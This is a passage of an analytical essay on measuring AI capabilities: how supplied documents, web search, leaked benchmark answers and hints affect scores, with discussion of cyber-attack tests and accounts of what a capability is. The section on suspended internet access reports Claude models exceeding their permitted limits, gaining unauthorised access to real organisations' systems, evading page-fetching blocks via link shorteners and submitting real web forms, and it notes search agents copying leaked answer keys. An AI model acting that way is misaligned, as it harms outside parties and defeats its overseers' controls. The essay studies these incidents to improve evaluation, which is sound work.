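Peng and colleagues add a third term, λ_c C, to the training objective. They have the original and unlearned models answer the same questions with the facts supplied, and C measures how much the two models' probabilities differ. Training now also rewards the unlearned model for using supplied facts as the original would. This change raised RMU's score with the facts from 0.00 to 0.99, while its score without them stayed near zero.

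Whether the change is an improvement depends on the purpose of the unlearning. Peng and colleagues have copyrighted chapters and personal records in mind. A company may have to remove these from its model's weights, but a user can still have a legitimate reason to paste them into a prompt. For hazardous knowledge, a developer might prefer the original RMU because it also stops the model from using pasted documents.

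In *UnUnlearning*, Shumailov and colleagues seem to have been wrong to expect the problem to be worse with imperfect unlearning than with perfect removal. In these experiments, imperfect methods blocked the use of supplied text, while O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models, which are closer to perfect removal, could still use it. Relying on this blocking effect would be unsafe in a model with public weights, because fine-tuning can undo unlearning. Peng and colleagues also tested only small models, of up to 8 billion parameters, mostly on simple questions about invented people.

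The last condition is that the text must be enough for the task. Shumailov and colleagues concede that models can't perfectly solve some tasks from descriptions alone. The open-book test doesn't show how common such tasks are, because its questions were meant to be trivial for a non-expert who had the abstract. Passing it shows that a model can find an answer in a short passage, whereas diagnosing a failed experiment may require combining several papers. In OpenAI's virus-shell test, the model fell short of the provisional mark even with 5,000 labelled examples.

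The amount of text a user needs also depends on how much the developer removed. One sentence can restore the model's knowledge of tigers because it still knows about cats and stripes. If the developer had removed those too, the user would have to explain much more, but the model would also be useless for questions about zebras. The same trade-off applies to Rathi and Radford's filter, which removed medicine but kept related biology that could help a model understand a medical text.

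Filtering training data doesn't stop a user who pastes a passage containing the answer into the prompt. In a longer project, filtering may still slow the user down, because they have to notice each gap in the model's knowledge and find something to fill it. Neither *Deep Ignorance* nor *UnUnlearning* measures how large this delay is.

### Measuring how much help the model received

Evaluators need a way to record how much help a model received, because succeeding with one hint is different from succeeding with ongoing help from an expert. *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (Phuong et al., Google DeepMind, 2024) proposed a unit for this, *expert bits*. *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale et al., 2024) describes and tests the method.

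At each step of a task, the model writes several possible next actions, and software ranks them by the probability the model assigns them. A human expert picks the first one on the list that would make progress. Picking the i-th action counts as log₂(i(i + 1)) bits of help, which is 1 bit for the first action, about 2.6 for the second and about 3.6 for the third. The total for the task is the sum over all steps.

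The formula comes from information theory, where learning that something is true conveys more information the less likely it was. It assigns the first option a probability of 1/2 of being correct, the second 1/6, the third 1/12 and so on, adding up to 1. From a total of b bits, an evaluator can estimate how often the model would succeed alone as 2 to the power of −b.

Suppose a task takes four steps, and the expert picks the first option twice, then the third, then the second. The expert's help counts as 1 + 1 + 3.6 + 2.6, or about 8.2 bits. The estimated chance of success without help is 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/12 × 1/6, or 1 in 288. If that estimate is right, an evaluator who let the model try alone would need 288 attempts on average to see one success. For a dangerous task, where even rare successes matter, an estimate that takes fewer attempts would be very useful.

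The estimates are far too low. Højmark and colleagues tried the method on ten harmless tasks with the older models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, and compared its estimates with 100 unaided attempts at each task. The method underestimated the success rate on all ten. In one task, the model had to keep doubling a number and submit each result. It succeeded in 96% of unaided attempts, but the estimate from expert bits was 0.4%. On a question about quantities of freon, the figures were 91% and 0.2%.

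The main problem is that every step adds at least one bit to the total, even if the model needs no help with it. If a task has eight steps and the model's first option is chosen at each one, the estimated success rate is only 1 in 256, or 0.4%. No formula for converting bits to probability could fix this, because adding trivial steps to an easy task, such as printing a greeting, could give it the same total as a hard task with a very different success rate. Underestimates are dangerous in a safety test because they make a capable model look incapable.

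Phuong and colleagues' other method splits a task into milestones. For each milestone, the evaluator starts the model with all the earlier ones complete and measures how often it reaches that milestone. Multiplying the success rates gives an estimate for the whole task, so rates of 50%, 40% and 50% give 10%. This worked well when Højmark and colleagues counted a run as successful only if it completed every milestone in order. When they counted any correct final answer, as a real user would, the estimates were too low, and the true rate fell outside the margin of error on seven of the ten tasks. Models sometimes reach the answer by a route that the evaluator didn't plan.

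Expert bits also leave out information given in the prompt. They count only the guidance an expert gives by choosing among actions the model has already written, so a manual pasted in at the start adds nothing to the count.

Other work uses simpler scales. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) proposes letting an agent (a model that carries out a task over many steps) try alone first, then allowing more help from a person in each round until it passes. The result is the least help the agent needed to pass. This can take a lot of testing, since the least independent agents would need five rounds. *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (2026) uses a five-point rating, from not completing the task to completing it autonomously. It takes no points off when the user supplies essential information the agent couldn't have known. That seems fair for ordinary office work,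 but in a test for misuse, the missing information may be the hardest part of the task.

A run described as autonomous can still include a good deal of given information. *Agent-written heuristics versus commercial solvers on unsolved job-shop benchmark instances* (2026), a study of factory-scheduling problems, separates autonomous runs from assisted ones, in which the researchers gave feedback and supplied papers. But the instructions for one autonomous task included the best known result, 412, and set 411 as the target. In another autonomous session, the agent received code from an earlier session. A target lets an agent check whether it has succeeded, and working code can save it much of the effort. The study reports these details, which helps readers judge how independent the runs were.

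For misuse tests, a better design would keep the task and model fixed and add one piece of information at a time. The evaluator could start with no help, then name a useful document, then supply the document, and finally point to the relevant passage. A large jump in success at one stage would show which information the model had been missing.

### Software flaws and the December 2026 network test

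Cybersecurity suits this design because public databases contain short descriptions of known software flaws, which an evaluator can include or leave out. In an early example, *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (2024), Fang and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 15 known flaws. GPT-4 exploited 13 of them (87%) when it had the descriptions and one (7%) when it didn't. It could often exploit a flaw once it knew what to look for, but it could rarely find one.

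The 2025 benchmark CyberGym tests models with four levels of information. At the lowest, the model gets only the vulnerable program's code. The next level adds a description of the flaw, the third adds a record of the crash it causes, and the fourth adds the developers' fix. The agents in the original study did better with more information.

These levels correspond to different real situations. Someone attacking a system whose owner hasn't installed an update may have both a description of the flaw and the fix, while someone looking for a new flaw has neither. A success rate that mixes the two situations would be of little use to a defender. Even when the evaluator controls the prompt, the model may use other information, as GPT-6 Astra did when it exploited a flaw it remembered.

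OpenAI sets its Critical threshold for cybersecurity near the no-information end of this scale. One way to meet it is to find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected, critical real-world systems "without human intervention". Because the flaws are unknown, the prompt can't include descriptions of them.

The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports a test close to that end of the scale. Zero Energy is a simulated company network with strong security controls, and the institute didn't deliberately plant a way in. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete its easier predecessor, which simulated a small, weakly defended network.

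GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs on Zero Energy. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated technical fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing.

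However, the models had some help. The institute had switched off their cybersecurity safeguards, the simulation had no security team, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. This access has the same effect on the result as a hint in the prompt, even though it isn't text, because the evaluator has done part of the task.

Repeating the test under the same conditions can't correct for the error. With 12 successes in 12 runs, GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate in this setup is probably at least about 78%, but that is its chance of finishing the task when it starts with the extra access. To estimate its chance of doing the whole task, evaluators have to multiply that rate by its chance of gaining the access unaided, as in the milestone method. If the model could gain access half the time, its overall success rate would be about half as high, unless it found another route.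 If it could gain access nearly every time, the error would have little effect on the estimate.

GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are weak evidence that the newer models' success reflects a real improvement. If Sol had the same extra access, that access alone wasn't enough to make the network easy.

The head start weakens the result as evidence that a model can carry out an entire attack without human help, but it is less reassuring to a company defending its own network, because real attackers often start with a stolen password or some other access. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded to the test by telling organisations to reassess their resilience now.

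## Information the model looks up

A model with a search tool has to do most of the research that a user has already done when they paste the right paper into a prompt. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe how such a model works in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*. The agent reasons about what it still needs and sends a query to a search engine, which returns a ranked list of links with short extracts. It opens some of the pages, pulls out what looks relevant, and then either searches again or answers. The agent they studied most closely, Tongyi Deep Research, took an average of 6 to 16 turns per question, depending on the test.

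### The steps of a search

A home brewer might ask a model why a batch of beer has stopped fermenting too early. The model has to write a search query, which is easier if it has learned that brewers call this a stuck fermentation. It has to find a relevant page and judge whether it is reliable, since brewing forums contain plenty of bad advice. It may have to combine sources, such as a troubleshooting guide and the yeast supplier's temperature limits. Then it has to apply the result to this batch, which the brewer may have described badly.

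A single score for a model with search combines its performance on all five steps. To separate them, an evaluator can do the steps for the model one at a time and measure how much the score rises. In the invented example of 100 laboratory questions, the model scored 55 with web search and 80 with the right manual in the prompt. The table breaks down that 25-point gap, again with invented numbers.

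| What the evaluator supplies | Steps left to the model | Correct answers out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | All five | 55 |
| Queries written by an expert | Finding, judging, combining, applying | 58 |
| The right pages, mixed with unreliable ones | Judging, combining, applying | 69 |
| Only the right pages | Combining, applying | 73 |
| The manual, which brings it all together | Applying | 80 |

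This model loses the most points, 11, in finding the pages, so a better search engine would probably help it more than better queries would. On the 20 questions it still gets wrong at the end, either it misapplied the manual or the manual wasn't enough.

A real test would need many more questions to detect the smaller differences. The steps also affect each other. A model that writes poor queries may revise them after getting useless results, but it can't if the evaluator sets the queries in advance.

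Reading the agent's log takes less work. If the right page never appears in it, the model failed at one of the first two steps. If the model opened the page and still answered wrongly, it failed at a later step. Outsiders often can't read the logs of commercial research agents, which, as Wang and colleagues point out, return only a summary and a list of links.

### The same model with search off and on

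Wang and colleagues ran Tongyi Deep Research on six sets of medical questions, first without web search and then with it. The last column of the table shows the gain from search divided by the share of questions the agent missed without it.

| Test | Search off | Search on | Gain in points | Gain as a share of earlier misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, medical subjects | 92.0% | 94.9% | 2.9 | 36% |
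| MedQA (US licensing exam) | 89.0% | 91.3% | 2.3 | 21% |
| Medbullets | 73.2% | 76.2% | 3.0 | 11% |
| MedMCQA (Indian entrance exams) | 72.5% | 87.3% | 14.9 | 54% |
| MedXpertQA (specialist exams) | 28.5% | 40.6% | 12.2 | 17% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, 149 questions | 15.4% | 24.8% | 9.4 | 11% |

Search raised the agent's score by four times as many points on Humanity's Last Exam as on MedQA. But the agent made few errors on MedQA without search, and search fixed about a fifth of them, compared with about a ninth on Humanity's Last Exam. An evaluator who reports only the gain in points will tend to understate how much search helps a model that already scores high.

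The gain from search varies similarly among other agents. Gemini Deep Research went from 97 to 99 on a sample of 100 MedQA questions. Wang and colleagues quote a rise from 25.4% to 38.6% for the 2025 model Grok 4 on the full Humanity's Last Exam, which has 2,500 expert-written questions from over a hundred fields. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) found that the gain can vary widely even for one agent. With search, Perplexity's Sonar Deep Research roughly tripled its score on Humanity's Last Exam and more than doubled it on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, but its score barely changed on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

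The gain from search on one test may therefore not hold for another. In biology, search would probably help more on tests of published facts than on the Virology Capabilities Test, whose questions are hard to answer by searching. The agents in these studies are also weaker than the best models of late 2026, which hold more information and may gain less from search.

Subtracting one score from the other also doesn't show how much information the model looked up, because an agent may already suspect the answer and search only to confirm it. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), a benchmark for search agents, raises the question in its subtitle of whether they are "Just Verifying What They Already Know". Such an agent still depends on held information, and might do much worse on a subject that its developer had filtered out of its training data.

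### Whether people could search for themselves

Search tools can give a model information that was filtered out of its training data. In a footnote, O'Brien and colleagues write that where such tools would supply the missing information, "LLMs are likely to offer limited uplift", because people could use the same tools directly. If they are right, the high scores of filtered models on open-book questions are less worrying than they look.

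The argument holds only if the information is online, anyone can use the search engine, and the user is about as good as the model at knowing what to search for, recognising a good source and applying the information.

Knowing what to search for is easy when the problem is common. A brewer who types "beer stopped fermenting" will find good advice without the technical term, because thousands of people have described the same problem in the same words. It is harder when the useful page uses unfamiliar terms, or when the searcher doesn't realize there is anything to look up. Someone who doesn't know that yeast is sensitive to temperature won't search for its temperature limits.

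A model can suggest the missing term only if it holds that term. This may strengthen O'Brien and colleagues' case for filtering, because a model that has never seen a subject's vocabulary also has to guess at search terms. Their open-book test involved no searching, so it doesn't measure how well filtered models write queries.

The evidence on whether models can recognise a good source is mixed. They can read far more pages than a person would, so they have more chances to notice when one page contradicts another. But in one log that Han and colleagues reproduce, an agent worked out an answer, found a different one in an online copy of the test, and went with the one it had found, much like a novice who trusts the first official-looking page. The copied answer was correct, so we can't tell from the log what the agent would have done with a wrong one.

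The last premise, that the user can apply what they find, is doubtful for novices, because specialists write for other specialists and leave out what those readers already know. Even experts may not get far with a search engine on practical questions. On the Virology Capabilities Test, virologists with internet access scored far below GPT-6.2 Astra working alone. But this comparison doesn't refute the footnote, because Astra used information it already held, and the footnote concerns models that lack the information and have to look it up.

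The time a model saves also matters. If a person needs 20 minutes to research a question that a model answers in two, a project with 300 such questions would take the person 100 hours and the model 10. Many people would give up long before finishing the research themselves, even though they could do it all without the model and, in that sense, it adds nothing.

The footnote is most convincing when a user with some training needs a single published fact and the model is as weak as the ones O'Brien and colleagues trained. It is much less convincing when a novice is working on a long project with a strong model that was filtered only on a narrow subject. Such a model can still translate, calculate, compare sources and explain a paper in simpler words, which a search engine that only returns links cannot do.

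A trial could test this by comparing three groups of similar people, all with web search. The first group has only web search, the second also has a filtered model that can search, and the third has the unfiltered version of that model instead. If the footnote is right, the first two groups should do about equally well. If the third group does better than the second, the difference would show the value of the information the model holds. A fourth group, with web search and an expert's reading list, would show whether finding the sources was the main obstacle.

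Trials with ordinary models, such as the one by Zhang and colleagues, can't separate these effects, because those models both hold information and can search for it. The filtered model would also have to be about as capable as current products. If researchers found no uplift with a 6.9-billion-parameter model, the most likely explanation would be that the model was too weak to help anyone.

### When an agent finds the test's own answers

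Many benchmarks are public, so an agent with web access can sometimes find the questions with their answers. Han and colleagues call this *search-time contamination*. Unlike ordinary contamination, in which the model sees the test during training, it can affect a model trained before the test existed.

Han and colleagues checked the logs of three Perplexity agents for copies of the tests on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets. The agents had retrieved a copy for about 3.4% of the questions on Humanity's Last Exam, about 1% on SimpleQA, and 2% to 4% on GPQA. To check whether those questions were just easier than the rest, the researchers ran them again with Hugging Face blocked, and accuracy on them fell by about 15%.

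That effect is large but limited to a few questions. Across all of Humanity's Last Exam it comes to roughly half a point, since 15% of 3.4% is about 0.5%. Small differences can still decide rankings on this test, where OpenAI's o3 led its o4-mini by only 2.2 points. The check also covered only Hugging Face addresses, so it missed any answers the agents found elsewhere.

Wang and colleagues studied leaks more broadly and distinguished three kinds. An agent may see links to the benchmark, open a page with the question or its source passage but not the answer, or open a page with both the question and the answer. Only the last kind reliably helped. On MedQA, the agent did slightly worse on questions where benchmark links appeared than on the others.

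The agent's searches returned full answers to 507 of the 2,089 MedMCQA questions (24%) and to about 1% to 8% of the questions on the other five tests. Because some websites list the options in a different order, the agent sometimes picked the wrong option at first, then corrected itself a turn or two later. It eventually got about 95% of the 507 right.

Even on MedMCQA, leaked answers explain only part of the gain from search. Leaving out the 507 questions lowers the score with search from 87% to about 85%, which is still far above the 72.5% without search. On MedXpertQA, the agent found answers to 23 of 2,450 questions, so these leaks can account for at most one of the 12 points it gained. (The method for detecting leaks isn't perfect. In a set that people checked by hand, it found 83% of them.)

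Wang and colleagues estimate the inflation on Humanity's Last Exam at up to 4%. This seems to be the difference between the agent's full score, 24.8%, and its score on questions where no benchmark links appeared, 20.8%. But the agent found explicit answers to only three of the 149 questions, which could add two points at most. The rest may come from other kinds of leak, or from one group of questions being easier than the other.

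A high leak rate doesn't necessarily inflate a score much, either. Gemini Deep Research visited pages with both the question and the answer for 60 of the 100 MedQA questions, but it had scored 97 without search, so the leaks could raise its score by at most three points.

A skill score is supposed to predict how a model will do on new questions, so copied answers inflate it. A problem that came up in a laboratory this morning has no posted answer key, so a model that got a tenth of its marks from answer keys will do worse on such problems than its score suggests.

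An evaluation of risk should still count some of the information the model finds. A reasonable rule is to count a page if it would exist even if nobody had written the test. A published paper would count under this rule, and a person with a real project could use it. Answers taken from a key on Hugging Face should be excluded from the score, because the key exists only because of the test.

Wang and colleagues found that Valyu Deep Research, which appears to search selected sources such as the medical database PubMed, retrieved no leaked answers on the MedQA sample but had a leak rate of 78% on PubMedQA, whose questions come from the abstracts of PubMed articles. Such leaks spoil a test meant to measure reasoning. But a competent researcher would find the relevant paper, and in a test for misuse, finding it is part of the capability the evaluator wants to measure, as is finding a public description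 of a software flaw.

An evaluator can report two scores, one that excludes every question with a leak and one that excludes only questions where the agent found a copy of the test.

### Choosing which web to search

The live web is closest to what people have when they use a product with search, but it is also the hardest to keep constant. If an evaluator tests two models six months apart, the second may do better only because someone has published an answer in the meantime. Researchers can also leak the questions by publishing an agent's logs.

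*Blocking domains* removes the most obvious sources of leaked answers but leaves the rest of the web unchanged. When Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face, overall scores on Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA fell modestly, far less than when they switched search off. They think much of the useful evidence, and possibly more leaked answers, is on other sites.

Blocking also assumes that the agent can't get around the block. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude used link-shortening services to evade the limits of its page-fetching tool. In others it worked around restrictions to reach data that required an access token or a fee. Some benchmarks rely on similar controls to keep their answers private, and Han and colleagues had warned in 2025 that agents might learn to bypass them. (The copies found in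 their own study didn't even require that, since other users had re-uploaded the restricted datasets without restrictions.)

A *cut-off date* limits the search to pages from before the test's release. Han and colleagues set it to the day before. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA were lower than with unrestricted search but well above those without search, so the older web contained a good deal of useful material. The drop doesn't show how much of the newer material was legitimate rather than leaked answers. The filter also relies on the dates websites give their pages, so undated pages can slip through. It does little for tests like MedMCQA, whose questions come from real exams and may have been on study websites for years before the benchmark was made.

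With a *stored copy of the web*, every model searches the same pages, and the evaluator can delete the test's answers before starting. Wang and colleagues recommend such a shared, isolated collection so that agents differ only in their model or their way of reasoning. But someone has to decide what to store. If the collection lacks a page the model needs, the model fails and appears less capable than it is. If the evaluator fills the collection with pages known to be relevant, the model finds them too easily, and the test measures reading more than searching.

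A stored copy seems the best of the four for comparing models. To estimate what a released product can do, the evaluator should include many irrelevant and unreliable pages in the copy and check it occasionally against the live web.

Evaluators can also search the logs for leaks afterwards, whichever design they choose. *Agent2World* (2025), a study of agents that write simulations, checked everything its research agent had retrieved for any run of ten words or symbols shared with the correct solutions. It found none in 50 cases from two benchmarks. With so few cases, the true rate of such matches could still be as high as about 6%. The check would also miss a reworded solution.

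### Anthropic's suspension of live internet access

In 2026, several incidents gave evaluators another reason to avoid the live web. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a set-up mistake had connected them to the real internet.

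In another case, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access while asking it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Internet access was then standard in the institute's cybersecurity tests but no longer is.

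In October 2026, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations after finding the cases of evasion described above. Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reports that the model had also submitted real forms on websites. Europa Press (2026), in *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA*, reports that the suspension is to last until the company can guarantee control of its agents.

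Suspending access to the live web protects outsiders, but it makes some capabilities harder to measure. If evaluators provide no substitute for the live web, their results omit the entire gain from search, which was 15 points for Tongyi Deep Research on MedMCQA.

A stored copy recovers much, but not all, of that gain. It leaves out anything published after the evaluator made the copy, such as a newly disclosed software flaw. It also usually can't reproduce a database that builds its pages in response to a query, or a forum where an agent could ask a question and wait for a reply. An agent that would have found an obscure source through such a database or forum will look less capable than it is.

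Tests without search can also miss changes in how a model behaves. O'Brien and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Yu and colleagues, which found that models often fail to behave safely once they have retrieval tools. A model that refuses a dangerous question offline may therefore answer it when it has search results. An evaluator can check for this with a stored copy if the copy contains the kind of page that changes the model's behaviour.

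## When success with outside information counts as the model's capability

Evaluators need to agree on what it means for a model to be able to do something before they can decide whether success with web search or a supplied document counts as the model's own capability.

### Reliable success when the model tries

Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, start from an old idea in philosophy that a person who would succeed at something if they tried is able to do it. In their version, a model can do X if, under some background conditions, it reliably succeeds at X when it "tries" to.

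The quotation marks are there because Harding and Sharadin don't assume that models have intentions. In their sense, a model tries to do X when doing X is the best explanation of its output. An evaluator can check this by changing the input. If a model is adding 23 and 34, its answer should change when 23 becomes 24 and stay at 57 when the word "plus" replaces the plus sign. If the user first tells the model to answer 57 to every question, the model gives the correct sum, but it would give the same answer for any other pair of numbers. Following the instruction explains the output better than addition does, so the answer is no evidence that the model can add.

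The background conditions are everything around the core network, including the prompt, the settings, any filters and any search tool. Harding and Sharadin treat only the network as the model, but they call this largely a convention. If evaluators kept another part of the set-up the same in every test, it would make sense to count it as part of the model too. Carro and colleagues adopt the distinction when they ask evaluators to report a system's identity separately from its operating context. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) applies a similar idea to single questions by labelling whether a model needs supplied text to answer them.

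Because one favourable set of conditions is enough, failure under other conditions doesn't show that the model lacks the ability. Harding and Sharadin apply this to safety training, which they say makes a model try harmful tasks less often but hardly changes how well it does when it tries. Their procedure therefore discards outputs that weren't attempts and scores the rest, much as SecureBio leaves out refused questions. OpenAI more cautiously counts refusals as successes, though the model would have failed some of those questions if it had tried. Harding and Sharadin also warn against drawing conclusions from a narrow range of attempts, which is a problem for any model that refuses most of a test.

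Harding and Sharadin's account has trouble with a model whose safety training worked perfectly. No prompt could make the model try, but it might still be true that it would succeed if it tried. Most people would say it had lost the ability. Harding and Sharadin suggest a possible amendment that would also require a route to success that the model has a real chance of taking.

### Absolute, contextual and reachable capabilities

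Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues (2023), in *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, look instead at a system's surroundings. They use three terms:

- *Absolute capabilities* are everything a system could do if it had any affordances one cares to imagine.
- *Contextual capabilities* are what it can do now, with the affordances it has.
- *Reachable capabilities* are its contextual capabilities plus whatever it could do after getting further affordances for itself.

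In one of their examples, a system can't add two six-digit numbers but can browse the web. Adding them is a reachable capability, because the system can find an online calculator, but not a contextual one. A chatbot in storage has the absolute capability to hold a conversation, but no contextual or reachable capability to do so until someone loads it.

New affordances, such as web access, leave absolute capabilities unchanged but can enlarge the other two sets. Sharkey and colleagues therefore want auditors to review any proposal to add affordances. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) later distinguished affordances from *permissions*, the authorisation to use them. A model that works around a block on certain websites has the affordance of web access but lacks permission to visit those sites.

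Sharkey and colleagues count more as part of the system than Harding and Sharadin do. They include the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions, placed before the user's text) and any database the system retrieves documents from. If a developer adds documentation for cyberattack software to either, the system's absolute capabilities may grow, but they stay the same if the documentation is only on the web, even when the system can browse.

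### Four hard cases

Suppose someone asks a model why a laboratory pump loses pressure after cleaning, and the model correctly answers that somebody refitted the seal backwards. It could have reached that answer in four ways.

| Source of the answer | Harding and Sharadin's account | Sharkey and colleagues' account |
|---|---|---|
| The model memorised this question and answer | It can recite the answer, which is no evidence that it can diagnose faults | Giving the answer is an absolute and a contextual capability |
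| The model searched the web | It can diagnose the fault, with search as a background condition | Giving the answer is a reachable capability if the system can browse |
| The user pasted in the manual | It can diagnose the fault, with the manual as a background condition | Giving the answer is a contextual capability; its absolute status depends on whether the manual is part of the system |
| The prompt contained the full solution | It is no evidence that the model can diagnose faults | Giving the answer is a contextual capability, and no rule excludes it |

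An evaluator can detect a *memorised answer* by changing the fault. If the pump was already losing pressure before anyone cleaned it, the seal is no longer the likely cause. A model that is diagnosing the fault should change its answer, while one that is reciting will still name the seal. Harding and Sharadin compare the reciting model to a man who has memorised which vases in a collection are forgeries. He can't detect forgeries in general, but he could do the job for an auctioneer who only showed him those vases. Similarly, some harmful tasks may need only one specific fact, in which case a memorised answer gives a user all they need for misuse. But when a question is supposed to represent a broad skill, a memorised answer inflates the score.

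An answer that the model looked up passes Harding and Sharadin's test if the model would have reached a different conclusion had the fault been different. An answer copied from a leaked test key would fail, because the model would keep giving the old answer even if the evaluator changed the question. Their account therefore supports excluding answers copied from a key while counting those found on ordinary web pages. According to Sharkey and colleagues, disconnecting a system from the web reduces its reachable capabilities but not its absolute ones, so a failure offline is little evidence of the system's full potential.

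Both accounts accept success with a manual that the user supplied, but they describe it differently. For Harding and Sharadin, the model is the same with or without the manual. Their general account therefore counts almost any model that reads well as able to diagnose pump faults under some conditions, even if none of its users own the manual. Their narrower version, for a particular product, considers only conditions that could arise in its use and is more useful for a release decision.

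Sharkey and colleagues count the manual as part of the system if it is in the developer's database, but not if it is on a website. It is less clear whether they would count text that a user pastes in. They write that a system has different absolute capabilities with a different prompt, but the prompts they list as parts of the system come before the user's text. O'Brien and colleagues propose connecting a filtered model to a database of sensitive papers for trusted users. On Sharkey and colleagues' account, this would create a more capable system that needs a new audit, while on Harding and Sharadin's it would put the same model in better conditions. On either account, an evaluator would have to test the model with the database connected.

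When the prompt contains the full solution, Harding and Sharadin's test excludes the result, because a model can pass by repeating what the user wrote. An evaluator could check for copying by planting a mistake in the solution and seeing whether the model repeats it. A model that corrects the mistake is doing at least some of the diagnosis itself. Sharkey and colleagues have no such test, because they aim to predict what a system might do, not to identify the skill behind it.

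Neither account defines when reading becomes copying. A prompt might list five likely causes, or give the solution for a similar pump. Sunehag (2026), in *From Grind to Grasp*, proposes a way to compare systems without drawing that line. The evaluator sets a *system boundary* by deciding whether "the system" means the weights alone or the whole workflow with its files and tools. Anything from outside the boundary counts as input. The evaluator then gives every system the same allowance of input and measures how much work each needs to reach a given standard. With the same manual, one model might find the fault in a single attempt and another in a hundred. Both can find it, but the difference matters to a user who can't tell which of the hundred answers is right. The evaluator must still decide how much input is realistic.

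### Counting the whole result or only the addition

Even when evaluators agree that a model did the work, they disagree about how much of the result matters for safety. One position, the whole-result view, runs as follows:

1. A test for misuse should help predict whether someone could cause serious harm.
2. The harm is the same whether a fact came from the weights, a website or a pasted paper.
3. Real users have websites and papers.
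4. The evaluator should therefore count whatever the model achieves with the resources a real user would have.

The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) is close to this view. It asks developers of the most capable general-purpose models to consider the software that others may foreseeably build around a model and the computing power available when the model runs.

A serious problem with the whole-result view is that it can make weak models look dangerous. If it is enough for a model to succeed when given the right abstract, as in O'Brien and colleagues' open-book test, almost any model that can read has the capability. Defenders can reply that a real user would have to find the abstract first, and that a weak model would probably fail at many other steps of a long project. This reply is good, but it makes the result depend heavily on whether the imagined user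 is a professional who owns the manuals or a novice who doesn't.

The added-value view starts from the decision that the test is supposed to inform:

1. A developer runs the test to decide whether to restrict a model.
2. Restricting the model can prevent only harm that would not happen without it.
3. Someone who could succeed with a library alone would succeed anyway.
4. The evaluator should therefore count only what the model adds.

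Vaccaro, Song and colleagues argue for this view in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026). They object that red-teaming, in which testers try to get harmful output from a model, usually stops once the output appears. Nobody then finds out whether a user could act on it, or what the same person could have done with a search engine.

A library can't apply a manual to a particular broken pump, and its books don't change when the question does, so on Harding and Sharadin's account it can't diagnose anything, although its reader can. A model can do some of the reader's work, which is why people worry about models more than about libraries. Supporters of the added-value view are therefore only partly right when they say, as they sometimes do, that if success with documents were enough, a library would have the capability too. Their comparison does show that a high total may depend heavily on the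 documents.

The added-value view faces a harder problem when two sources duplicate each other. Suppose a person could succeed with either a published manual or a model. Whichever one they already have, the other adds nothing. Measured one at a time, neither seems to add any danger, although the person would fail with neither. Supporters of Vaccaro and colleagues could answer that each measurement is about a single decision. Withholding the model would change nothing while the manual is freely available, and an authority that could restrict both should measure what they add together. This answer is sound, but it means that a finding of no added danger can become outdated without any change in the model, for example if the publisher withdraws the manual.

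The whole-result view and the added-value view can both be correct about the same set of scores, because they are partly about different claims. The whole-result view is usually about what a user can do with the model, and the added-value view is about how much less the user could do without the model. Harding and Sharadin separate "the model can do X" from "a user can do X with the model", and leave the second kind of claim for another paper.

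### Sharing credit between a document and a model

Even the added-value view doesn't always give one number. In an invented example, a person attempts a harmless task that evaluators score out of 100.

| | Without the model | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| **Without the document** | 20 | 40 |
| **With the document** | 40 | 80 |

The model adds 20 points for someone without the document and 40 for someone with it. The document likewise adds 20 points without the model and 40 with it. Having both adds 60 points, but the separate gains come to only 40. The other 20 points appear only when the person has both, perhaps because the model explains parts of the document that the person couldn't follow. No experiment can show which of the two those points belong to, since taking away either one removes them. (In the example of 100 laboratory questions, the two gains overlapped instead.)

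The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, divides such gains by averaging what each contributor adds over all the orders in which they could arrive. The model adds 20 points if it comes first and 40 if it comes after the document, so its share is 30. The same calculation gives the document 30, and the two shares add up to 60.

The 30 is a fair share in the sense that equal contributors get equal credit and the credits add up to the total gain. It is also the average gain from the model in a population where half the people have the document. If 90% had it, the average gain would be 38 points, and if 10% had it, 22. The four original scores are more useful for a release decision, because the 30 doesn't match any individual's gain or predict the effect of withholding the model. Everyone in the example gains either 20 or 40 points from the model, and a person with the document would lose 40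 points without it.

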